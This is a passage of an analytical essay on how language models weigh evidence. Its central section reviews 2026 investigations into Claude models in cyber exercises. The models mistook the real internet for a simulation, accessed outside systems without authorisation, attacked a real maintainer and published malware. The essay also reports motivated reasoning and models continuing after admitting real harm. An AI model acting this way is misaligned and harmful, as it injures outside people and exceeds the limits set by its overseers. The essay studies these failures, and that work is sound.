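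The proof also assumes that the hidden states stay within a fixed size, which alone implies that the preference for one answer over another cannot grow forever. The theorem adds that the preference settles at a limit instead of continuing to fluctuate. In six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the estimated limit predicted with an average accuracy of 80% to 86% whether 1,000 copies would change the answer. The accuracy depended on which of the two answers, if either, was correct. The estimate used hidden states from a run with 1,000 copies, so it was not a forecast from the question alone.

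Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. This is true in the limit of many copies, but the early copies can still move a model much further than they should. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test with false capitals, a single extra copy had a large effect and further copies added little. Hu and colleagues' theorem also does not cover contexts with many different passages, which are the usual case for an agent.

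### Where no single prior fits

Predictable revisions, like those of the biochemistry models, are a sign that no single prior fits a model's behavior. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for such revisions by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities for the tenth answer should equal those for the first. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently drawn answers beforehand removed most of the drift. Falck and colleagues had found similar failures on artificial tasks in 2024 and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues' result is milder, but a model whose average stays stable could still update wrongly on individual runs.

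The order effects in many of the experiments above are another departure from Bayesian inference. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that these effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model can stay close to it, and that averaging the model's predictions over different orders never moves them further away and often moves them closer. This may partly explain why Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which describes averages, fits so well. An assistant that reads a set of emails in a single order doesn't benefit from this averaging.

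The prior a model states can also depend on the order of the questions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2025), GPT-4o's median stated prior was 95% (odds of 19 to 1) when researchers asked for likelihoods first and 80% (4 to 1) when they asked for them afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a small difference in the opposite direction, with medians of 93% and 95% respectively. The coin experiments found the same kind of instability in the weight of a belief. Filbry and colleagues found that their models contradicted themselves mainly across separate chats. They suggest that the models have learned the rules of probability but lack a lasting shared representation to keep their answers consistent.

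The inference account therefore works best as a description of a model's average behavior within one prompt format. It is harder to apply to the agent that might be in a perfect replica, because the agent's conclusion depends on a prior of about 1%, and a model's stated prior can change several-fold with the order of the questions. Defending the agent's reasoning would require obtaining that prior in the same context, before the first surprising observation, and checking that it stays about the same when the question is reworded.

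## Agents that explained away signs of the real internet

Between January and July 2026, several Claude models faced much the same question as the hypothetical agent that might be in a perfect replica of the internet. Anthropic had given them capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems and, in the worst case, published malicious software that ran on real machines.

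Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out in July and put most of the blame on the test set-up. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were simulations. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now sees two faults in the models. One is recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even if that could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify the model's actions.

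The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had its own incident in July 2026, after deliberately switching on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was more cautious than Anthropic about the model's beliefs. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied that question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

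Anthropic built the models and the institute ran the test that went wrong, so neither is a neutral investigator. Both have arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review their transcripts, but neither analysis includes any findings from METR.

### The same outputs, alone and during the run

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run and reached the real internet at about action 30. At action 81, it noted that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July account, it concluded this because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and because the clocks showed 2026. Both are weak evidence of a simulation, because any model in real use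 will meet dates, and often certificates, newer than its training data.

From then on, the model mostly interpreted new signs of reality as part of the simulation. After finding several real internet domains, it remarked on how elaborate the simulated internet was.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs by showing each tool output to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run, and asking whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. It did the same for an unreleased research model of similar ability, which had used about 50,000 tokens during its own run to test whether the internet was real. The table compares those answers with what each model wrote in its chain of thought during the run. The research model's figures cover only the part of its run when it was testing the internet.

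| | Called real when shown alone | Called real during the run | Called simulated during the run | Ambiguous or no stance during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The 79% and 1% figures aren't directly comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer a question, while the model in the run only happened to comment. Silence alone can't account for the gap, since even if Mythos 5 would have answered "real" every time it said nothing, the total would reach only 28%. But the 72% is less reliable than it looks, because a model that has adopted "the sim" as its name for its environment will use the name in sentences that don't weigh any evidence. The research model is a fairer comparison because it was actively trying to answer the question, and its gap is about two to one.

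Showing an output on its own to a fresh copy of the model also removes context that the original had good reason to use. The copy can reasonably judge the output real, while the original, trusting the prompt's statement about internet access, can reasonably judge it simulated. This defends the original's judgment of a single output, but a long run of real-looking outputs should overturn even a strong prior unless the model considers a perfect replica of the internet plausible.

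Two further tests would show how much of the gap is bias. The first is to ask the model the same question during the run, after each output. The second is to give the fresh copies the original prompt along with the output, to see how much the prompt alone lowers the 79%. Anthropic reports neither test, although it did something close to the first.

### Admissions that fell as the evidence grew

Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The share stayed near 60% until about action 170 and then fell to about 15% by action 250. It later dropped almost to zero and was still there when the model carried out the plan at about action 1,400.

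This is stronger evidence of bias than the 79-to-1 comparison, because here the model had to answer and had its full context. An ideal observer with a strong prior for a simulation might have had a low rate of admissions throughout, but it would have had no reason to start with a high rate that fell while most of the incoming outputs looked real. Some of the actions the question asked about were less harmful than others, but that can't explain why admissions were lowest at the most harmful step.

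The software compacted the context twice during the run, replacing the earlier text with a summary. Admissions fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, before settling near 30%. A summary contains no new evidence about the world, so what the model said about its situation depended partly on how the earlier text described that situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summary in their own incident called a real person a "persona" and used the word "sim", and they replaced such wording in their experiments.

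They also edited a summary to state repeatedly that the target was a real person, let Mythos 5 continue, and asked about that person after every turn. The longer the model worked, the more often it answered that the person was simulated. These replays used simulated tools, so some of the growing suspicion may have been correct. Anthropic's questions don't have this problem, because the outputs in its transcript came from the real internet.

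Other answers changed without new evidence. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it reverted to certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Anthropic then asked why it was going ahead, without giving any new information about the target, and the model called its estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

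### Changing what the agent knew

The model could have produced this pattern by giving conflicting inputs too little weight. It could also have engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring a conclusion because it allowed the task to continue. Or the conclusion may have made little difference, and the model would have gone ahead regardless. Editing the evidence can help separate these explanations, since a model that only underweights evidence should act differently once the edits change its belief.

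Anthropic reran Mythos 5 for five turns from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, just before it committed to the plan. It edited the preceding output so that details such as certificates pointed more clearly to either the real internet or a simulation. At action 67, with clues pointing to the real internet, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still left the exercise's boundaries in about 45% of runs, whichever clues it saw. At action 58, it left them in between 74% and 89% of runs, again with no clear effect from the clues. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

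The rise to 88% probably exaggerates how far the belief moved, because the figure counts any mention that the target may be real, including hedges. When the researchers asked at the end of the reruns whether real people or systems might be affected, 17% of answers after clues to reality said they would or might be, compared with 10% without any edit and 3% after clues to a simulation. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap. If the belief barely moved, it is less surprising that the actions stayed the same.

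Still, an agent can have a reason to stop even if it isn't sure that a system is real. Mythos 5 had written that the plan would be wrong on the real internet, so even a modest chance that it was on the real internet should have counted against the plan. It also never tested systematically whether the internet was real, which would have taken little effort compared with the hundreds of actions it devoted to the plan. On five occasions it noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, but it never did so when considering a harmful step.

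Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the institute's incident. They took the summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a software project, and added up to 16 clarifications to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. The table shows the main results of both investigations. The two rows about clarifications come from Järviniemi and colleagues and the rest from Anthropic.

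| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet was real | No clear change |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | Never continued on the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | 16 clarifications in the summary | Continued in all 25 runs |
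| Mythos 5 | The same 16, plus a section headed DO NOT ATTACK | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of a real company's | Backed off in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | An opening to its own reasoning that called the situation real | Backed off in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Acted on the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
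| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | Acted on it in 23% of runs, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted on it |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the simplest case. It already thought its target was a real company, and said so in response to 89% of direct questions. It had found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and assumed the owners had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real therefore added nothing new, but a notice about permission contradicted its assumption. Its fault was failing to question that assumption in all but 1.5% of the reruns.

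The research model's actions depended heavily on what it concluded about its situation. It had broken into an outside system, later recognised a real company and stopped, which the July account described as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. In reruns from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which suggests the original stop was lucky. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might never have stopped.

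The results for Mythos 5 seem to conflict. A single line about the host always stopped the original plan, so whether the target was real had some effect on the model's behavior. Yet 16 clarifications never stopped it. After about four, the model answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it had clearly processed them. Better reading of the evidence won't stop an agent from acting against the right answer it gives when questioned.

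Position may explain some of the difference. The single line appeared in the latest output, right before the step it concerned, while the clarifications were part of a long summary that also recorded an attack already under way. The institute also used a broader measure, since it counted preparing a harmful action as continuing.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though it depended on how the question was worded. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued in situations where they said, if asked, that continuing would harm real people. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap, while the others showed little or none. Many of the runs contained no sign that the model had considered the matter. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about real harm appeared in 11% to 57%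 of the runs in which it continued.

### A reminder that faded after one turn

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going largely because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message near the harmful steps that limited the scope to the systems and accounts named in the task. They varied how many of the model's turns came between this message and the point where the model had to choose its next action.

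| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The first turn accounts for 35 of the 50 points lost. Dilution of attention is a poor explanation for such a sudden drop, because one turn adds little to a context that already has dozens or hundreds of turns.

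The turn's content is a more likely cause. The intervening turns apparently came from the original transcript, so the model had produced them before anyone added the reminder. In the edited version, the agent therefore appears to read an instruction to stay in scope and carry on anyway. A model that continues text consistently with what came before would treat this as evidence of how the agent behaves, much as a history of wrong sums made further wrong sums more likely. The model may also infer from the operator's silence that its conduct was acceptable.

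For the same reason, the 40% is the reminder's success rate for an agent that has already ignored it three times, not for any agent three turns after someone sends it. In a live run, nine in ten models would have stopped at once. To measure the effect of distance alone, the researchers could put three turns of unrelated work between the reminder and the next action.

### Arguments that only pointed one way

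Järviniemi and colleagues looked for motivated reasoning in the models' arguments. They asked each model whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 gave the most of these per answer. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to be there whether or not the maintainer is real.

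Some of the other arguments were circular. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer. This assumes the point in question, that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 21%, it pointed out that the project matched the exercise's theme, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. It occasionally treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a good simulation, although such consistency is, if anything, evidence of a real world.

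All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were motivated to reach that conclusion, but the test's design makes the pattern likely even without a motive. The maintainer was real, so models had good arguments for saying so and needed bad ones only to deny it. Comparing the number of errors across models is more informative. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. A balanced test would also include simulated targets, to see whether models make equally bad arguments that those targets are real.

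Motive is hard to distinguish from context here because, in every run where a model took the real internet for a simulation, that reading was both the established one and the one that let it continue. A model that fits new inputs to its earlier reading would make the errors that Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and so would a model that prefers whatever lets it continue. Psychologists have described a similar tendency in how people judge evidence, called biased assimilation.

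The institute's edited summaries come closest to separating the two explanations, because they stated that the maintainer was real while the task still favoured concluding that he was not. Mythos 5 drifted back towards concluding that the maintainer was not real. This is only moderate evidence for motive, since the summary also contained a long record of preparations for the attack and the replay took place in a simulation.

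The research model gives better evidence, because Anthropic could remove the pressure to continue. The model's assigned target had automatically shut down after 24 hours, which left the model with a task it couldn't complete. The researchers reran it with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When it started from the discovery that the target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When it started from the period when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The model relied much less on the idea that the internet wasn't real once it had an acceptable way to stop, although the instruction also hinted at the true explanation for the missing target, so the incentive wasn't the only thing that changed.

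In another rerun, the same model saw only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. It interpreted them correctly and never attacked, but then always looked for another target that might be simulated. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a software fault stopped it. It eventually broke into an outside system that it mistook for part of the exercise.

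The research model also admitted its bias when Anthropic asked, at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of the answers, it also concluded that the environment was real. These admissions deserve little weight because Anthropic stated in the question that the model had accepted one kind of evidence and explained away the other, and language models often agree with a user who criticises them.

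Anthropic also looked for doubts that the models did not express. One tool describes a model's hidden states in words, and for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description indicated that something was real. A second tool found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive, and the first tool can invent content. It might also describe a web page as real because the page looks real, whatever the model believes about the network behind it. The 44 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool also describes something as real when a system is simulated.

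Motivated reasoning best fits the research model's behaviour. Its actions depended on whether it concluded that the internet was real, and it tended towards whichever conclusion let it continue the task. Mythos 5 misread its situation more severely, but the misreading explains less of its behaviour. Correcting it with facts often left its actions unchanged, while an explicit prohibition or a plain statement about the next step usually changed them. This is closer to indifference about whether the internet was real than to underweighting the evidence, but the indifference was not complete, since the model did avoid targets that it could no longer describe as simulated.

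### What training changed

Models may start out expecting to be in a simulation, with good reason, because much of their training takes place in one. Anthropic searched the training records for cases in which a model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming that a website or program wasn't real. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer tasks whose intended solution didn't work. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Its excuse was that it was in a sandbox, which was true. A model that learns from such episodes could come to strongly expect to be in a simulation and to treat simulation as permission to misbehave, and both would do harm outside training.

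Anthropic found no single root cause, and the records don't show that training steadily rewarded the habit. In the computer tasks where it was concentrated, the habit fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a rule doesn't matter because the tests won't check it, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes and did not increase in any of the five models Anthropic examined.

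Anthropic found that some of its training tasks, which it calls alignment environments, reduced biased reasoning. These tasks have an obstacle that makes them impossible, and they reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. It released the version without them, which its staff found much more usable, but now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

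To measure their effect, the researchers resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of alignment environments. They then ran each version five times through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint in mid-training | 5.2 | 6 |
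| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Same checkpoint, continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

Ordinary training lowered the mean by 1.1 points, and the version with more alignment environments lowered it by 2.4. These environments train a model to recognise when to give up, but not to judge whether a network is real. If they also improve how it argues about the evidence, that further supports motive as a cause. However, the comparison uses only one training run of each kind, and Anthropic built and chose the scenarios because they elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other existing models. Any model that wasn't used to choose the scenarios will tend to look somewhat better on them.

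The score is also a poor guide to how much harm a model does. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning. But in a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had mean bias scores below 2 but still took such an action in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had described something about its situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

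Järviniemi and colleagues got much lower figures for the newer models. In their 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. They counted only that step, whereas Anthropic counted any severely harmful act and used an automated tester that tried to provoke one. Both sets of tests were simulated, so a model that said so was right, and its behavior may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

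Later Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think the two explanations can't be confidently separated using their data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation, although the work was real.

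## Which accounts of human perception and judgement carry over

An agent that finds signs of the real internet and calls them an elaborate simulation resembles people in some well-known psychology experiments, who saw or concluded what they expected despite evidence against it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for such errors, but a language model could make the same errors for a different reason. Similar behaviour is enough to predict when a model will go wrong, though the mechanism matters more for judging whether a remedy that works for people will also help a model.

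### Playing cards in the wrong colour

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students playing cards one at a time, lengthening the exposures from 10 milliseconds to one second. Some were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They counted a card as recognised once a student had described it correctly twice in a row. Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but at one second they still missed about a tenth of the trick cards.

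The students' errors followed their expectations, and 27 of the 28 reported a normal card in place of a trick one at some point. For example, they called the red six of spades either an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. Bruner and Postman called this dominance, because either the shape or the colour decided the answer and the student misreported the other. Half the students also made compromises on the red trick cards, such as seeing a spade as purple. One saw the red six of clubs as an ordinary six of clubs lit by red light. This student accepted the redness but still believed the clubs were black, much as Mythos 5 accepted real internet domains as parts of an impressive simulation. Sixteen students became confused for a while, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

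Needing more time for a trick card is not in itself an error, because such cards are rare and an ideal observer would also want more evidence before reporting one. Normal cards are also easier to recognise, because their colour and shape point to the same suit and a glimpse of either may be enough. It is harder to excuse the six cases in which a student kept giving the expected answer for more than 50 exposures and never recognised the card. Bruner and Postman thought that a first guess could become fixed after very little confirmation, such as a heart looking somewhat like a spade.

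The interpretation of the experiment is in some doubt. *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one repetition, with a mixed outcome. In *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (2011), which reports that repetition, Horner and Tung judged their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

The original experiment also showed that experience with trick cards made later ones easier to recognise.

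| What the student had already seen | Average time needed for the next trick card |
|---|---|
| No cards | 360 ms |
| Only normal cards | 420 ms |
| One trick card | 230 ms |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 ms |

These averages are too high to fit the overall figure of 114 milliseconds, since every student's first trick card belongs in one of the top two rows. Bruner and Postman presumably averaged in different ways, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. Practice with the apparatus can't explain much of the trend, because seeing normal cards didn't help.

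If models behave like these students, their wrong answers should mostly be the expected ones, and examples of exceptions should help more than examples of ordinary cases.

### Animals with an extra leg

The closest test on machines uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. Like the trick cards, these pictures contradict knowledge from long experience, which in a model is parametric knowledge. Most of the results therefore concern context–memory conflict and are less informative about expectations that build up within a context.

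Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no errors on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, they were right 2% of the time and gave the usual number 94% of the time. If the models were only counting badly, they would sometimes have answered six, as well as four, for a five-legged puma.

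Vo and colleagues also tested 78 people on the animal pictures. After seeing an altered picture for 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. After two seconds, they were right 94% of the time and gave the usual number 5% of the time. People who get only a glimpse make the same kind of error as the models, but much less often, and they mostly avoid it when they look longer. The picture stays available to the models throughout, but asking them to double-check their answers raised their accuracy across all the tasks by less than three percentage points.

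People and GPT-4.1 both make mistakes about optical illusions, but apparently for different reasons. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and people still see a difference even when they know there is none. GPT-4.1 answered 92% of questions about six classic illusions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 5% when researchers altered the drawings to reverse the right answer. It apparently repeated the textbook answer whatever the drawing showed.

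One test came closer to an established context because the expectation came from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, changed one cell, and asked models what was in it. The models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers gave the number that fit the pattern. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward the surrounding pattern. But the altered cell differed from the pattern by only one mark, so a model that was off by one in a random direction would match the pattern about half the time, which makes this much weaker evidence than the results with animals.

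### Seeing the leg and not counting it

Vo and colleagues argue that when an image shows an animal with an extra leg, the part of the model that processes images detects the leg, but the language part overrides it. In the small model LLaVA-OneVision-S, a probe on the image features could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The full model was right only 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

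The gap between those figures probably exaggerates the override. The probe could have detected traces of the image editing rather than the number of legs. The full model also scored only 66% when telling four plain rectangles from five, so it counted poorly even when no familiar answer could interfere. Models trained to point at the objects they count provide better evidence that the pictures are clear enough to count from. Molmo-72B counted the animals' legs correctly 90% of the time when it pointed at them. But merely telling the five leading models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

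Later models still make these errors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these figures come from a majority vote among 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual number. Each question had four options, so a wrong answer picked at random would be the usual number about a third of the time.

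Recognising the animal seems to trigger the error. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models whose attention the researchers examined also paid more attention to those parts when they answered correctly. Boosting that attention raised average accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model, so lack of attention explains only a little of the problem. Vo and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

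Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the four models tested, much less than in the coin experiments. The gain may have been smaller because a model can write down and count every coin toss, whereas reasoning about a picture helps only if the model first extracts the right details from the image.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found similar drops across a wider range of altered images, from 78.3% to 46.7% in GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompts made the test deliberately hard by reminding the model of the usual fact before asking about the image.

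The strongest recent models are better at counting in general. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports a visual counting score of 82.7 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 94.0 for people. That score doesn't show whether Astra would still count four legs on a five-legged puma. Many counting errors may also be unrelated to expectations. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models tested before Astra all failed on 61.8% of the counting items.

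The effect of experience also has a parallel in models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 example pictures, some ordinary and some altered, in the prompt with their correct answers. The largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy rose 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. On counting, it rose 29.4 points on altered pictures but fell 6.3 on ordinary ones. Better perception should not have lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas a weaker expectation of the usual number would produce both changes. The researchers did not test whether ordinary examples alone would fail to help, as normal cards failed to help Bruner and Postman's students.

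Examples don't always correct a model's expectations. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of one normal and one five-legged animal before each question. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Some of o4-mini's reasoning questioned the label on the five-legged example and so discounted the evidence meant to change its expectation.

Bruner and Postman's account therefore describes the behaviour of many vision-language models well, particularly their tendency to replace an exception with the familiar version. It doesn't explain it, because the students had too little time to see the card properly, whereas the models were given the whole image.

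### Averaging a prediction and an input

Predictive coding is a detailed theory of how expectations shape perception. In the version that Rao and Ballard published in 1999, each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. The lower area sends back the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The higher area then revises its estimate to reduce the error, and the process repeats until the prediction roughly matches the activity. When Rao and Ballard trained such a network on natural images, some of its units responded to a short line but stopped responding when the line grew longer, as some cells in the visual cortex do. These units responded less because a longer line is easier to predict from its surroundings and so produces a smaller error.

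Not every error deserves the same response, since some inputs are noisy. In 2010, Feldman and Friston proposed that attention adjusts how strongly each prediction error counts, according to its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a reliable input has high precision. If a person expects the value μ with precision π_p and receives an input *x* with precision π_s, the best estimate is

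$$\hat{x}=\frac{\pi_p\,\mu+\pi_s\,x}{\pi_p+\pi_s}=\mu+\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_p+\pi_s}\,(x-\mu)$$

The second form starts from the expectation and adds a share of the prediction error. The formula is Bayes' rule when both the expectation and the noise follow a bell curve.

Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 °C, with a standard deviation of one degree, and a thermometer with a standard deviation of two degrees shows 26 °C. The precisions (one divided by the variance) are 1 and 0.25, so the best estimate is 21.2 °C. If the thermometer's standard deviation were half a degree, the best estimate would be 24.8 °C.

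Now suppose the person treats the expectation as four times as precise as it is. With the first thermometer, the estimate is only about 20.4 °C. Treating the thermometer as a quarter as precise as it is would give the same result, because the estimate depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. The person's confidence would differ, with a standard deviation of about half a degree in the first case and one degree in the second. If an answer moves too little, we therefore can't tell from that alone whether the prior is too strong or the input gets too little weight.

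The same ambiguity affects explanations of hallucinations. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* points out that a person could hear a voice that isn't there because the expectation of a voice is too precise or the evidence of silence is not precise enough.

Powers, Mathys and Corlett tested the first idea in 2017 by pairing a checkerboard on a screen with a faint tone, so that people came to expect the tone when they saw the checkerboard. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the task as 12 blocks of 30 trials, with tones set to be detected 75%, 50% or 25% of the time and a growing number of trials with no tone. After conditioning, all participants confidently reported some tones that weren't there, and people with a history of hallucinations did so much more often. Using a statistical model of the answers, the researchers attributed this difference to giving too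 much weight to prior beliefs.

That interpretation is plausible but not settled. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* notes alternatives, and *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* describes conflicting evidence about which expectations matter. Some studies suggest that people prone to hallucinations rely more on what the experiment has just taught them, while others suggest that they generally expect to hear speech in noise.

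Vision-language models also report things that aren't there. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part from an image, such as one of an animal's four legs, models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with only 22% to 36% when parts were added. This resembles hearing an absent tone, except that the expectation came from training. A close copy of the human experiment would pair two events repeatedly within a prompt, leave one out, and ask whether it had occurred. *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli* notes that people rely more on expectations when sensory data are less informative, so the experiment would also need to make the input hard to detect, but text doesn't become faint as a tone does.

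### Where precision weighting fails for a transformer

Under precision weighting, a more reliable input should count for more. In Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues' experiments, two small language models barely responded to the stated accuracy of a hint, but the models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

The ratio of the two precisions, which is another way to write the weight of a belief, should also stay the same when only the question changes. The expectation about the room has a precision of 1 and each reading of the first thermometer has a precision of 0.25, so the expectation counts as much as four readings. In the coin experiments, however, the weight of the same tosses changed with the wording of the question and the form of the record. Models that answer immediately therefore don't seem to have a stable precision for their beliefs.

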